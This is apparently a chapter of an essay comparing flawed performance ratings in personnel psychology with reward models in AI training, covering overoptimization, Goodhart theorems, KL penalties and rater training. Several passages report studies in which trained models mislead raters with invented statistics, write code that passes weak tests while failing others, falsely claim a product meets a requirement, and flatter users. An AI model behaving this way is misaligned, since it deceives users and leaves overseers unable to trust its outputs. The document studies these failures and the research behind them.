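John Jenkins, who led the navy's research, wanted to know whether the tests also picked good combat pilots. His team asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would want to fly with and two they would not. The pilots named 4,325 men. Jenkins concluded that none of the tests built to predict success in training predicted the combat measures "to any marked degree". He concluded the same about the army's combat measures, which included photographs of bomb strikes and ratings of effectiveness.

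Two things could have hidden a relationship between skill in training and skill in combat. First, the men who reached combat had already passed the tests and the training, so their scores varied less than those of the original applicants. If a test correlated 0.5 with combat skill among all applicants, and selection halved the spread of scores, the correlation among the remaining men would be only about 0.28. Second, the nominations were opinions, and about 60% of the men named received only one. If the nominations had a reliability of 0.25, the correlation would halve again to 0.14, which Jenkins's team could fairly have described as no marked prediction.

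Thorndike pointed out that passing training also mattered for its own sake, because a cadet who failed would never fly in combat. Still, for most of the war the psychologists had excellent validity figures but no evidence about whether their tests picked good combat pilots. They couldn't have found out from the training data, however much they collected.

### Ratings against results

*On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer et al., 1995) combined studies of employers that had both supervisors' ratings and a count of results, such as sales or units produced. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.39 after statistical corrections, so they shared about 15% of their variance.

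This doesn't show that supervisors overlook the other 85%. A supervisor may be rating how an employee treats customers while the company counts only what she sells. Thorndike noted that when two intermediate criteria disagree, it isn't always clear which is the standard and which is being tested.

*The RealHumanEval* (2024) made a similar comparison for AI. More than 200 programmers solved coding problems, most of them with help from one of seven language models. Models with better scores on standard coding tests generally made the programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the scores. The programmers' preferences, measured by how often they accepted a model's suggestions or copied its code, did not track their performance. Seven models are too few to measure this relationship precisely, and a programmer may reasonably like an assistant that saves her effort but not time. Still,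 the results give developers little reason to expect that training a model on accepted suggestions would make programmers faster.

### What raters of AI responses miss

A supervisor has usually watched an employee for months, but a person who rates AI responses typically sees one exchange, spends a few minutes on it, and often has no practical way to check the claims. She also gives her rating before anyone has acted on the response. An expert with more context, more time and a way to check claims could find a false statement or a bug, but she still couldn't see consequences that haven't happened yet.

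Much of the early evidence concerned factual errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that overall scores gave these errors little weight, and it also tested whether a confident tone hides them. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Paid raters marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The raters missed some factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded authoritative.

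Raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks were not fully independent. Still, the result is hard to explain by carelessness alone, because careless raters should miss errors in both kinds of answer.

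In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a policy is trained against judgements like these. One policy answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answers. Another wrote short programs. Both before and after each policy was trained, people judged whether its output was correct. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, could run the programs, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

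| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

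The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three. For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the raters' error rate rose by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to programs that didn't work.

The question-answering policy had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and plausible invented evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The policy had also invented evidence before training, but that evidence often made no sense. The raters put in no less effort after training. They used the full three minutes on the answers and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

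Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on whether the output was correct. Those policies became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result is weaker evidence about ratings than it looks, because no reward model learned from raters in that experiment. The researchers rewarded the policies for passing two simple tests because their raters checked programs in much the same way, writing about 2.4 simple tests for each. The policies were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and are long outdated, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The experiment's lasting contribution is its explanation that a policy can raise its score by making errors harder to find, without making fewer of them. Later research has focused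 more on consequences, which even a rater with unlimited time could not observe.

### Rating with hindsight

A rating given straight after a conversation depends partly on how the user expects things to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. She buys nothing if the chatbot admits this, but if it claims that one of them is 8K, she buys it, leaves happy and only later finds out that the claim was false.

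Liang and colleagues scored the true benefit to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so paying twice as much as necessary scored 0.5.

They then trained chatbots on two kinds of feedback. A large language model played the customer, talked to two versions of the assistant, decided what to buy, and said which service it preferred. It gave immediate feedback straight after the conversation, and hindsight feedback after learning how the purchase had turned out. As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose while the true benefit fell below zero, but with hindsight feedback both rose.

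Next, 200 people used the finished chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
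| True benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would think the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings also had no significant correlation with how much they benefited. This is some of the clearest evidence that an immediate rating can miss what a user wants most.

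It is less clear that hindsight ratings would solve the problem outside the experiment. People rated the finished chatbots, but only a language model gave feedback during training. The participants' hindsight was also incomplete. They learned whether the product was suitable but not whether a cheaper one would have done, so someone who paid twice as much as necessary had no reason to give a lower rating. Participants who bought nothing got no new information, even if the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable product.

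The outcome of buying a television is easy to simulate because the shop has a list of the television's features, but there is no such list for a decision to change careers. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no incentive to lie, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. That seems right about false claims, but if the simulation consistently makes quitting a job look better than it is, the chatbot will learn to recommend quitting.

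Sometimes even real hindsight may not help. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

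These participants were hearing praise of themselves, like the ChatGPT users who clicked thumbs-up on flattering replies and unlike hired raters. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, so we don't know how many relationships suffered. Asking the participants again a month later might not reveal the harm either, because someone who never apologised wouldn't know whether an apology would have saved the friendship.

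### Results are flawed criteria too

If ratings miss the results, a developer could try to train on the results themselves. *Procedures in employment psychology* took this position for hiring in the 1920s, calling output "by all odds the best criterion" as long as it depends mainly on the worker's own ability and persistence. That condition often isn't met. For example, a mediocre salesperson with a rich territory can outsell a better colleague with a poor one. Gottfredson reports that critics faulted sales and production records for covering only part of the job and for reflecting conditions that workers can't control.

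The wartime psychologists had hoped that objective scores would be the ideal criterion, but Thorndike describes how hard these were to use. One such score was the average distance by which a trainee bombardier missed the target. The median estimate of its reliability was 0.08, even though it seems to measure exactly what a bombardier is supposed to do. So even a perfect test of bombing skill would correlate only about 0.28 with the score. Where the bombs fell also depended on the pilot, the weather, badly adjusted bombsights and physical differences between practice bombs.

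Instructors' ratings were much more reliable, at about 0.80 when summed over several check flights in primary pilot training. But Thorndike warned that instructors might agree because they had all heard about a man's reputation. In another case, instructors rated airplane commanders on about ten traits and also said how much each trait mattered. They ranked likeableness as the least important, but it correlated most strongly with their overall ratings.

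By Thorndike's reasoning, the bombing scores could still be the better criterion for research, because averaging many scores reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias towards likeable men that the raters share. The same could be true of outcome data in AI training, where a developer may have millions of conversations to average over. This argument holds only if the noise is unrelated to the responses. If people with serious illnesses receive more cautious advice and also have worse outcomes, training a policy on outcomes could penalise cautious advice for harm that the illnesses caused.

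Automatic checks avoid much of this noise, but they can be just as incomplete. A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. Code can pass every test and still be insecure, slow, or impossible for others to maintain. Wen and colleagues trained a policy with a reward based on two simple tests per problem, and it began to write more tangled programs with fewer reusable parts. In one example, its program passed every test the rater thought of but only 27% of the full set for that problem. The untrained policy's program passed 58%, but it failed the rater's first test. This fits a formal result, explained in the next section, about what happens to qualities that a reward omits.

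A fuller set of tests would have caught that program, though not its poor readability. Checks are easier to repair than ratings in one respect, because a developer who finds a gap can add a test for it and run that test on every program the policy writes, whereas raters would have to look at everything again.

### How far automatic checks have replaced raters

Developers now rely heavily on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program replaces the reward model. The program may compare a final answer with a known one, run unit tests, or check a formal proof line by line. Spangher, Huang and colleagues write in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) that developers improve modern models mainly with such checks and with written principles and scoring guides. Other AI models usually apply these principles and guides. Developers have not made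 public how much they still use human ratings.

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure what automatic checks and written criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, software, law and fiction, together with verdicts that people had already given for their own purposes. Their 42 tasks included predicting whether the maintainers of a software project accepted a proposed change and predicting which academic papers won prizes.

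For each task, the researchers compared three predictors. The first used only features that a program can measure, such as how many failing tests a code change fixes. The second added scores that a language model gave on written criteria. The third also took the text as input and learned directly from past verdicts. If the measured features and written criteria captured everything that people respond to, the third predictor would do no better than the second.

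It did better than the written criteria and programs in every field. They fell short by 8% to 26% on the mathematics tasks and by 8% to 28% in software engineering, and the gaps were largest in peer review and creative writing. Human annotators who examined where the gaps arose pointed to work that was novel, surprising or clearly written.

One objection is that the researchers may have missed some criteria. They estimated how many they had missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the animals in the latest catch already carry tags from earlier catches, few remain uncaught. Similarly, if a new round of searching mostly turns up criteria they already have, few useful criteria should remain undiscovered. They concluded that undiscovered criteria could not account for the gaps. Their conclusion assumes that the search finds the most useful criteria early, although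 they allowed for a few exceptions.

A more serious difficulty is that the third predictor learns what people chose, which may not be what was best. The researchers removed influences they could identify, such as the time of day someone posted a text, but fashions and prejudices in the writing itself are harder to remove. The gap may therefore come partly from quality that the checks miss and partly from influences like these, which the checks should leave out.

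Even so, the mathematics tasks show how much people still have to decide after a program has checked the work. One task drew on Mathlib, a shared library of proofs for the proof checker Lean. Lean can check that a proof is correct, but the library's maintainers decide whether it is worth including and whether others will be able to build on it. Most requests for advice, explanation or consolation have no equivalent of Lean.

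People also decide what the program checks. Thorndike held that psychologists can only choose an ultimate criterion by reasoning, because there is no higher standard to test it against. Whoever writes the unit tests for a coding model also has to choose by reasoning what to test. If that person doesn't think to test for security, the reward will omit it as completely as a rating made in ten minutes would.

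## What each fault does to the reward model and the trained policy

A flaw in the ratings can be too small to matter when a psychologist compares two hiring tests. The four views disagree about whether it stays small once a developer trains a policy on the resulting scores. On the noise view, a nearly correct reward model should produce a policy nearly as good as a perfect reward model would. Critics argue that training drives the policy towards the reward model's errors. Either can happen, and arithmetic from personnel selection helps show when each does.

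### What a validity coefficient is worth

In 1946, Hubert Brogden, who later classified criterion biases with Taylor, worked out how much an employer gains from an imperfect test. He divided the improvement from hiring the top scorers by the improvement from hiring the people who would turn out to be best. This ratio equals the validity coefficient, so a test with a validity of 0.4 captures 40% of the possible gain.

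Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, restates this result and gives the reasoning behind it. Suppose performance rises in a straight line with the test score, and express both in standard deviations from the average. An applicant with a score of *z* then has an expected performance of *r* times *z*, where *r* is the validity. Some applicants will do better than that and some worse, but over a whole group these errors average out:

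average performance of those hired = r × their average test score

If the call-centre manager uses the exercise with a validity of 0.4 and hires people who average one standard deviation above the mean on it, their performance will average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. (The 40% interpretation also requires scores and performance to have distributions of the same shape.)

The rule also covers *best-of-n sampling*, in which a developer has a finished model write *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, much as an employer hires one applicant out of *n*. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the highest reward averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean with 4 responses, 1.77 with 16, and 3.24 with 1,000. Multiplying this figure by the correlation between reward and quality gives the expected gain in quality, in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9,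 the developer gets 90% of the gain she would get from a perfect reward model, whether she chooses from 4 responses or 1,000. Choosing more strictly therefore doesn't magnify small flaws in the reward model, which is the best argument for not worrying about them.

The argument holds only if the reward model is as accurate at the top of its scale as elsewhere, and a correlation can't confirm that. *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* (Allred, 1991) describes two made-up sets of 1,000 workers for whom a test has the same validity of 0.65. In the first set, everyone with a high test score performs well, while low scorers vary widely. In the second, low scorers all perform badly, while high scorers vary widely. A developer who keeps one response in 1,000 uses only the top of the scale, so she would do much better with a reward model that behaves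 like the test in the first set than with one that behaves like the test in the second.

### How a small contamination grows

Suppose raters like quality, *q*, but also give half a point for each unit of a surface feature, *f*, such as length. The reward model has learned their taste exactly:

reward = q + 0.5f

Among the original model's responses, quality and the feature are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The reward's standard deviation is then √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12, and its correlation with quality is 1/1.12, or 0.89. Choosing the highest-reward response out of 16 raises quality by 0.89 × 1.77, or 1.58. A perfect reward model would raise it by 1.77, so the contamination removes about a tenth of the possible gain.

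Suppose the policy learns to vary the feature four times as widely, while the raters' standards and the reward model stay the same.

| Choosing the best of 16 | Original responses | Feature varies four times as widely |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with quality | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Gain in reward | 1.97 | 3.95 |
| Gain in quality | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Gain in the feature | 0.79 | 6.32 |

The gain in quality has halved, but the developer, who sees only the reward, thinks that the gain has doubled.

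The spread of a feature here represents how easily the policy can change it. A chatbot can make its answers longer much more easily than it can know more, so training the policy will tend to favour length.

Quality still rises in this example because the feature is harmless. If each unit of it instead made a response 0.2 points worse for the user, choosing the best of 16 from the original responses would still leave her 1.42 points better off than choosing at random, and few people would notice the harm. With the wider spread, choosing the best of 16 would leave her 0.47 points worse off than choosing at random.

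Randomly flipping labels doesn't in itself favour any feature that a policy could learn to exaggerate, although Wu's reward models relied more on length as more labels were flipped. So the noise view's optimism about single choices between responses can be correct for random errors but wrong for tastes that raters share.

A reward model can also pick up a contaminant from raters whose judgement is good. Suppose raters prefer that a chatbot ask a follow-up question because doing so usually leads to better advice. The reward model may learn to reward the question itself, and a policy trained on it may keep asking questions and never give the advice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that this kind of mistake leads to severe misalignment in one constructed example, and argues that even a slight confusion between means and ends can cause it.

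### Why the usual correction fails

Personnel psychologists have long known that a test looks less valid in a group that has already passed some selection, as the wartime combat pilots had. The group's scores vary less than the applicants' did, which is called *range restriction*. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, simulated 5,000 people for whom a test correlated 0.60 with performance. Among the half who scored highest, the same test correlated only 0.398 with performance.

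Range restriction can even make the better of two tests look worse. In another of their examples, one test correlates 0.50 with performance and a second correlates 0.45. If an employer hires the top 30% on the first test, the correlations among the people she hired are 0.29 for the first test and 0.33 for the second, because hiring on the first test narrows the range of its scores more.

A standard formula estimates the correlation in the full group from the standard deviations of the test scores in the two groups. It turned the 0.398 back into 0.577. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) also describes the opposite problem, *range enhancement*, in which a sample varies more than the population and the correlation comes out too high.

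In the example, training the policy doubles the standard deviation of the reward from 1.12 to 2.24, but the correlation between reward and quality falls from 0.89 to 0.45. The wider spread looks like range enhancement, and the standard formula for that case predicts that the correlation will rise to 0.97. The formula assumes that the line predicting quality from reward has the same slope for the original and new responses, and that quality varies equally around it. In the example, an extra point of reward goes with 0.8 points more quality among the original responses but only 0.2 among the new ones, and the scatter of quality around the line doubles. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's accuracy on older responses to work out how well it will do on a trained policy's responses, even if she knows how much the spread of scores has grown.

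Selection researchers have also had trouble applying figures from one group to another. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that meta-analyses took range-restriction corrections from studies of applicants and applied them to studies of existing employees, where range restriction is usually slight. About 80% of the studies were of existing employees. They estimate the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in an influential earlier summary. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* objects that Sackett and colleagues mostly just undo the earlier corrections.

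### When raters miss something that matters

Deficiency can do more harm than contamination, but it can also do none. Suppose the true value of a response is the sum of two qualities, *q*₁ and *q*₂, and raters see only *q*₁. For a piece of advice, *q*₁ might be how decisive it is and *q*₂ how well it covers the exceptions. If the two are unrelated, choosing the highest-rated of 16 responses raises *q*₁ by 1.77 and leaves *q*₂ at its average, so the user loses nothing even though the raters missed one of the two qualities.

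But decisive advice tends to skip the exceptions. If the correlation between the two qualities is −0.6 and each has a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of 16 still raises *q*₁ by 1.77 but now lowers *q*₂ by 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06. The user gains 0.71 overall. If *q*₂ instead has a standard deviation of 2, it falls by 2.12 and the user loses 0.35. The reward's correlation with true value is then −0.12, so by Brogden's rule every increase in selection lowers true value further. With the best of 1,000 responses, the user would lose 0.65.

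How much the missing quality varies therefore matters as much as how strongly it conflicts with the others, and training can change both. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes an early example. Before developers had reward models fitted to human preferences, some trained translation and summarisation systems on scores that counted how many words an output shared with a human-written text. These scores ignored fluency, which probably did little harm while most outputs were fluent anyway. But systems trained on them learned to produce text that scored highly and didn't read as normal language. Later scores that compared meanings greatly reduced the problem.

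Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about omitted qualities. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about, and give an AI system a reward that covers only some of them. The theorem needs these conditions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. Once the system has used them all, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
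- The reward is continuous and rises with each attribute it covers.
- The system pushes the reward as high as it can go.
- For any level of utility, the possible states of the world that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

Each attribute also has a minimum value. Under these conditions, for any level of utility, however terrible, the system will eventually push the person's utility down to that level or below if an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.

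The proof starts with the set of possible states whose utility is at least the chosen level *u*. This set is closed and bounded, so one of its states has the highest reward. From that state, lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward covers leads to another possible state with a higher reward. The new state's utility must be below *u*, because no state with utility of at least *u* has a higher reward than the first state. A system that keeps raising the reward will eventually pass the first state's reward, and from then on utility stays below *u*.

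In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two because the others are hard to measure. As the system optimizes for those two, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens when they reward any other pair.

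The theorem describes optimization that continues indefinitely, but real training stops. It also doesn't guarantee a loss if the omitted attribute can't fall very far. A chatbot's reply can leave out only so many exceptions, and for some questions the worst case is merely annoying, though for advice about medication or money it is much worse. The increasingly tangled programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues fit the pattern, since the reward depended entirely on passing two simple tests and not on readability. But nobody checked whether readability fell because sacrificing it helped the policies pass the tests or only because the reward did nothing to preserve it.

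### Rare but enormous errors

During training, developers usually penalise the policy's *KL divergence* from the original model, which measures how far the policy has moved from it. They divide the policy's probability of writing a response by the original model's probability of writing it, take the logarithm, and average over the responses the policy writes. Training maximises the policy's average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the original model.

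*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. It shows that, in that case, whether the penalty protects users depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of a value above *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Otherwise it has a *light tail*, as the normal distribution does.

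A policy can raise its average reward by about 1 if it behaves like the original model but occasionally writes a response with a huge reward. It could earn 100 points 1% of the time, or 1,000 points 0.1% of the time. The table gives the approximate KL divergence for each option. The original model's chance of exceeding a reward of *x* is 1/*x*³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−*x*) in the light-tailed case.

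| Reward of the rare response | How often the policy writes it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

When the distribution of rewards has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same benefit for an ever smaller penalty for departing from the original model by using rarer responses with more extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. If the extreme rewards are errors, users of that policy are no better off than they were with the original model.

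With light tails, however, loosening the penalty can raise true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove this for cases where true utility and the error are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit. Only part of the gain in reward then comes from the error.

Something similar happens when a developer keeps only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error has a heavy tail and utility has a sufficiently lighter one, raising the threshold eventually leaves responses that are no better than average, because nearly all of them passed because of error in the reward. Brogden's linear relationship between score and performance doesn't hold in that case.

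Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model scored highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 points of reward, at a divergence of more than 13, compared with 1.84 for choosing the best of 16 responses.

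This is reassuring about those two models, but it is weak evidence about larger or newer ones. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors probably aren't independent of utility in practice, so the favourable theorem may not apply. But they prove only that a bad policy exists when tails are heavy, and ordinary training may never reach it. Capping the reward would rule out such a policy. Errors of this kind needn't come from the raters, since a reward model can give an absurd score to a strange response that no rater has seen.

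### What experiments have measured

*Overoptimization* happens when a developer optimises a policy so heavily against a reward model that real quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

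The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, best-of-n sampling followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. The gold score peaks at a distance of α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with the logarithm of *d* in place of the second *d*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

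Larger reward models had a smaller β and so allowed more optimization before the decline. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because by Brogden's rule they would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the reward. Gao and colleagues think most of the decline came from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. This is similar to the contamination example, except that here the raters never preferred answers longer than was useful.

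The experiment's greatest limitation is that the "true" reward was a model whose labels matched its own scores exactly. It had no shared biases or blind spots, because its scores defined what was correct. The experiment therefore shows that overoptimization can happen even with perfect ratings but, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, not how much worse contaminated or deficient ratings would make it.

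Recent work by Aouad and colleagues has the same limitation, but their square-root law also implies that the divergence a developer allows during optimisation should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the number of labels limits the policy's gain, more optimisation brings little benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested this on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The gain grew very slowly as they added labels. If it were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because the plain logarithm fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy,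 so they could not observe a policy learning to exaggerate a feature.

Researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the ratings to see what flawed ratings add. Two of the experiments on deficiency had one. Wen and colleagues checked whether answers and programs were correct, and Liang and colleagues calculated how much simulated shoppers actually benefited. Both used small or simplified settings, and neither measured how the damage grows with each training step as precisely as Gao and colleagues did. But they are better evidence that optimising against flawed approval can leave people no better off, or worse off.

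### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

A KL penalty limits the damage from every fault by limiting how far the policy can move in any direction, but it doesn't correct any of them. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. The developer still has to decide when to stop, and she can't tell from the reward, which keeps rising after quality has peaked.

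The penalty also affects how often the trained policy gives the minority what they prefer when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer lists and 40% prefer paragraphs. By the Bradley–Terry formula, lists earn 0.4 points more. The ideal policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β). If the original model used lists half the time and β is 1, the trained policy will use them 60% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, it will use them 98% of the time. With no penalty, it will always use them. So even if every label accurately records what a rater wants, training with a small penalty can make the policy follow a modest majority almost every time.

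An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that a developer trains separately and then combines, for instance by averaging their scores or using the lowest. It reduces errors that differ between the models. Suppose each reward model in the original contamination example also makes errors of its own, with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best of 16 with one model raises quality by 1.18, and choosing with the average of five models raises it by 1.47. Adding more models can't raise the gain above the 1.58 of the original example, because they all learned to favor the feature from the same raters. An ensemble also won't detect a quality that none of the raters saw. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of a 2023 study, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

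Fresh labels help with responses that the first raters never saw. The developer trains the policy for a while, asks people to compare its new responses, updates the reward model and continues. If the reward model wrongly gives longer answers higher scores every time, raters can now reject the overlong ones. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting a given amount of training into *k* such rounds raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to the logarithm of *k*. They didn't test this, and the formula must fail if the rounds become too short. It also assumes that the fresh labels are right, but raters who prefer padded answers will keep preferring them in every round.

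Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for deficiency, one of which is to stop the system from changing any attribute that the reward omits, so that every increase in reward also increases utility. A KL penalty is a crude version of this, since a policy that stays close to the original model will probably keep most of its unmeasured qualities. The full remedy is hard to apply because the developer would need to protect attributes she may not have thought of.

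The second remedy is to keep changing the reward. At each stage, the person rewards the attributes that would currently give her the most benefit for the resources they use, and she changes the list before the attributes left off it have fallen too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves her situation at every stage if the system moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. But in their model she can see the whole state of the world, including the attributes she left out. A rater who can't tell that a chatbot has recommended the wrong dose won't know to add accuracy about doses to the list.

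## Whether rubrics, rater training or model raters repair the labels

Penalties and ensembles limit the damage from flawed ratings but do not improve the ratings. Employers spent most of the twentieth century trying to improve their ratings of workers. They rewrote the forms, trained supervisors and argued over whether to abandon ratings altogether. AI developers can try a close equivalent of each, and they can also replace human raters with language models.

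### Rating forms and rater training

On an ordinary form, the supervisor decides what "exceeds expectations" means. A *behaviourally anchored rating scale* describes what an employee at each level does. For handling complaints at the call centre, a 7 might read "calms an angry caller and solves the problem in one call", and a 1 might read "transfers the caller without explanation". Psychologists introduced these scales in 1963 and worked on them and competing scales for decades.

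The gains from redesigning rating scales were small. In 1980 Frank Landy and James Farr, who had both developed such scales, reviewed hundreds of articles on performance ratings. They found no clear evidence for any one format and called for a moratorium on research into formats, according to *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*. The National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991) adds that research on scales had tended to treat every difference between raters as error, an assumption that defenders of rater disagreement reject.

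Most of the research on new formats judged them by whether they reduced halo, leniency and other so-called rater errors, which weakens the case against them. Suppose an employee deserves a 6 for punctuality, a 6 for accuracy and a 6 for courtesy. A supervisor who gives three 6s is right, but her ratings look like halo because they are all the same. If a trainer warns her about halo and she gives a 7, a 6 and a 4, she shows less halo but is now wrong about two of the three. Research on rating accuracy, including work by Kevin Murphy and William Balzer in 1989, found that measures of rater error are almost unrelated to accuracy. Training raters to avoid these errors therefore changed their ratings without reliably making them more accurate.

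*Frame-of-reference training* does better. Trainers explain what each dimension means, show examples of good and bad performance, and have raters practise and compare their scores with the correct ones. Researchers typically measure accuracy by showing all raters the same filmed performances and comparing their scores with the pooled judgement of several experts. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined more than four times as many studies as an earlier meta-analysis and concluded that the training makes ratings more accurate.

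There is less evidence that this training helps outside such experiments, where there is rarely an expert standard to compare with. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive the training or not before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, although 47 surgeons are too few to rule out a moderate one. Another experiment tested the parts of the training separately. Practice with feedback made raters more accurate, while teaching them the standard increased their agreement with each other but not their accuracy. Higher agreement after a training session therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the labels have improved.

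In AI, the equivalents are written guidelines and practice sessions. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health advice still applied different standards after practising together. OpenAI's researchers agreed far more often once they discussed the summaries, but a company can't spend that much time on every label.

Guidelines can still have a large effect when they change what raters are judging. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, labels from raters instructed to judge harmlessness produced a reward model that resisted jailbreaks far better than the one trained on labels from raters instructed to judge helpfulness. Research on rating forms mostly tried to get supervisors to judge the same thing more accurately. Anthropic's instructions changed the criterion, which is easier to do and affects the labels much more clearly. The new criterion may still be the wrong one, because when raters follow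 a developer's guidelines faithfully, their labels also leave out whatever the guidelines leave out.

### What raters are trying to achieve

People who redesign rating forms or train raters assume that raters would judge accurately if they knew how. Murphy and Jeanette Cleveland argued in the 1990s that supervisors often do know who works well but have reasons not to record it. A high rating avoids conflict, gets the employee a raise and makes the supervisor's own team look good. Few employers reward accurate ratings or penalise inflated ones.

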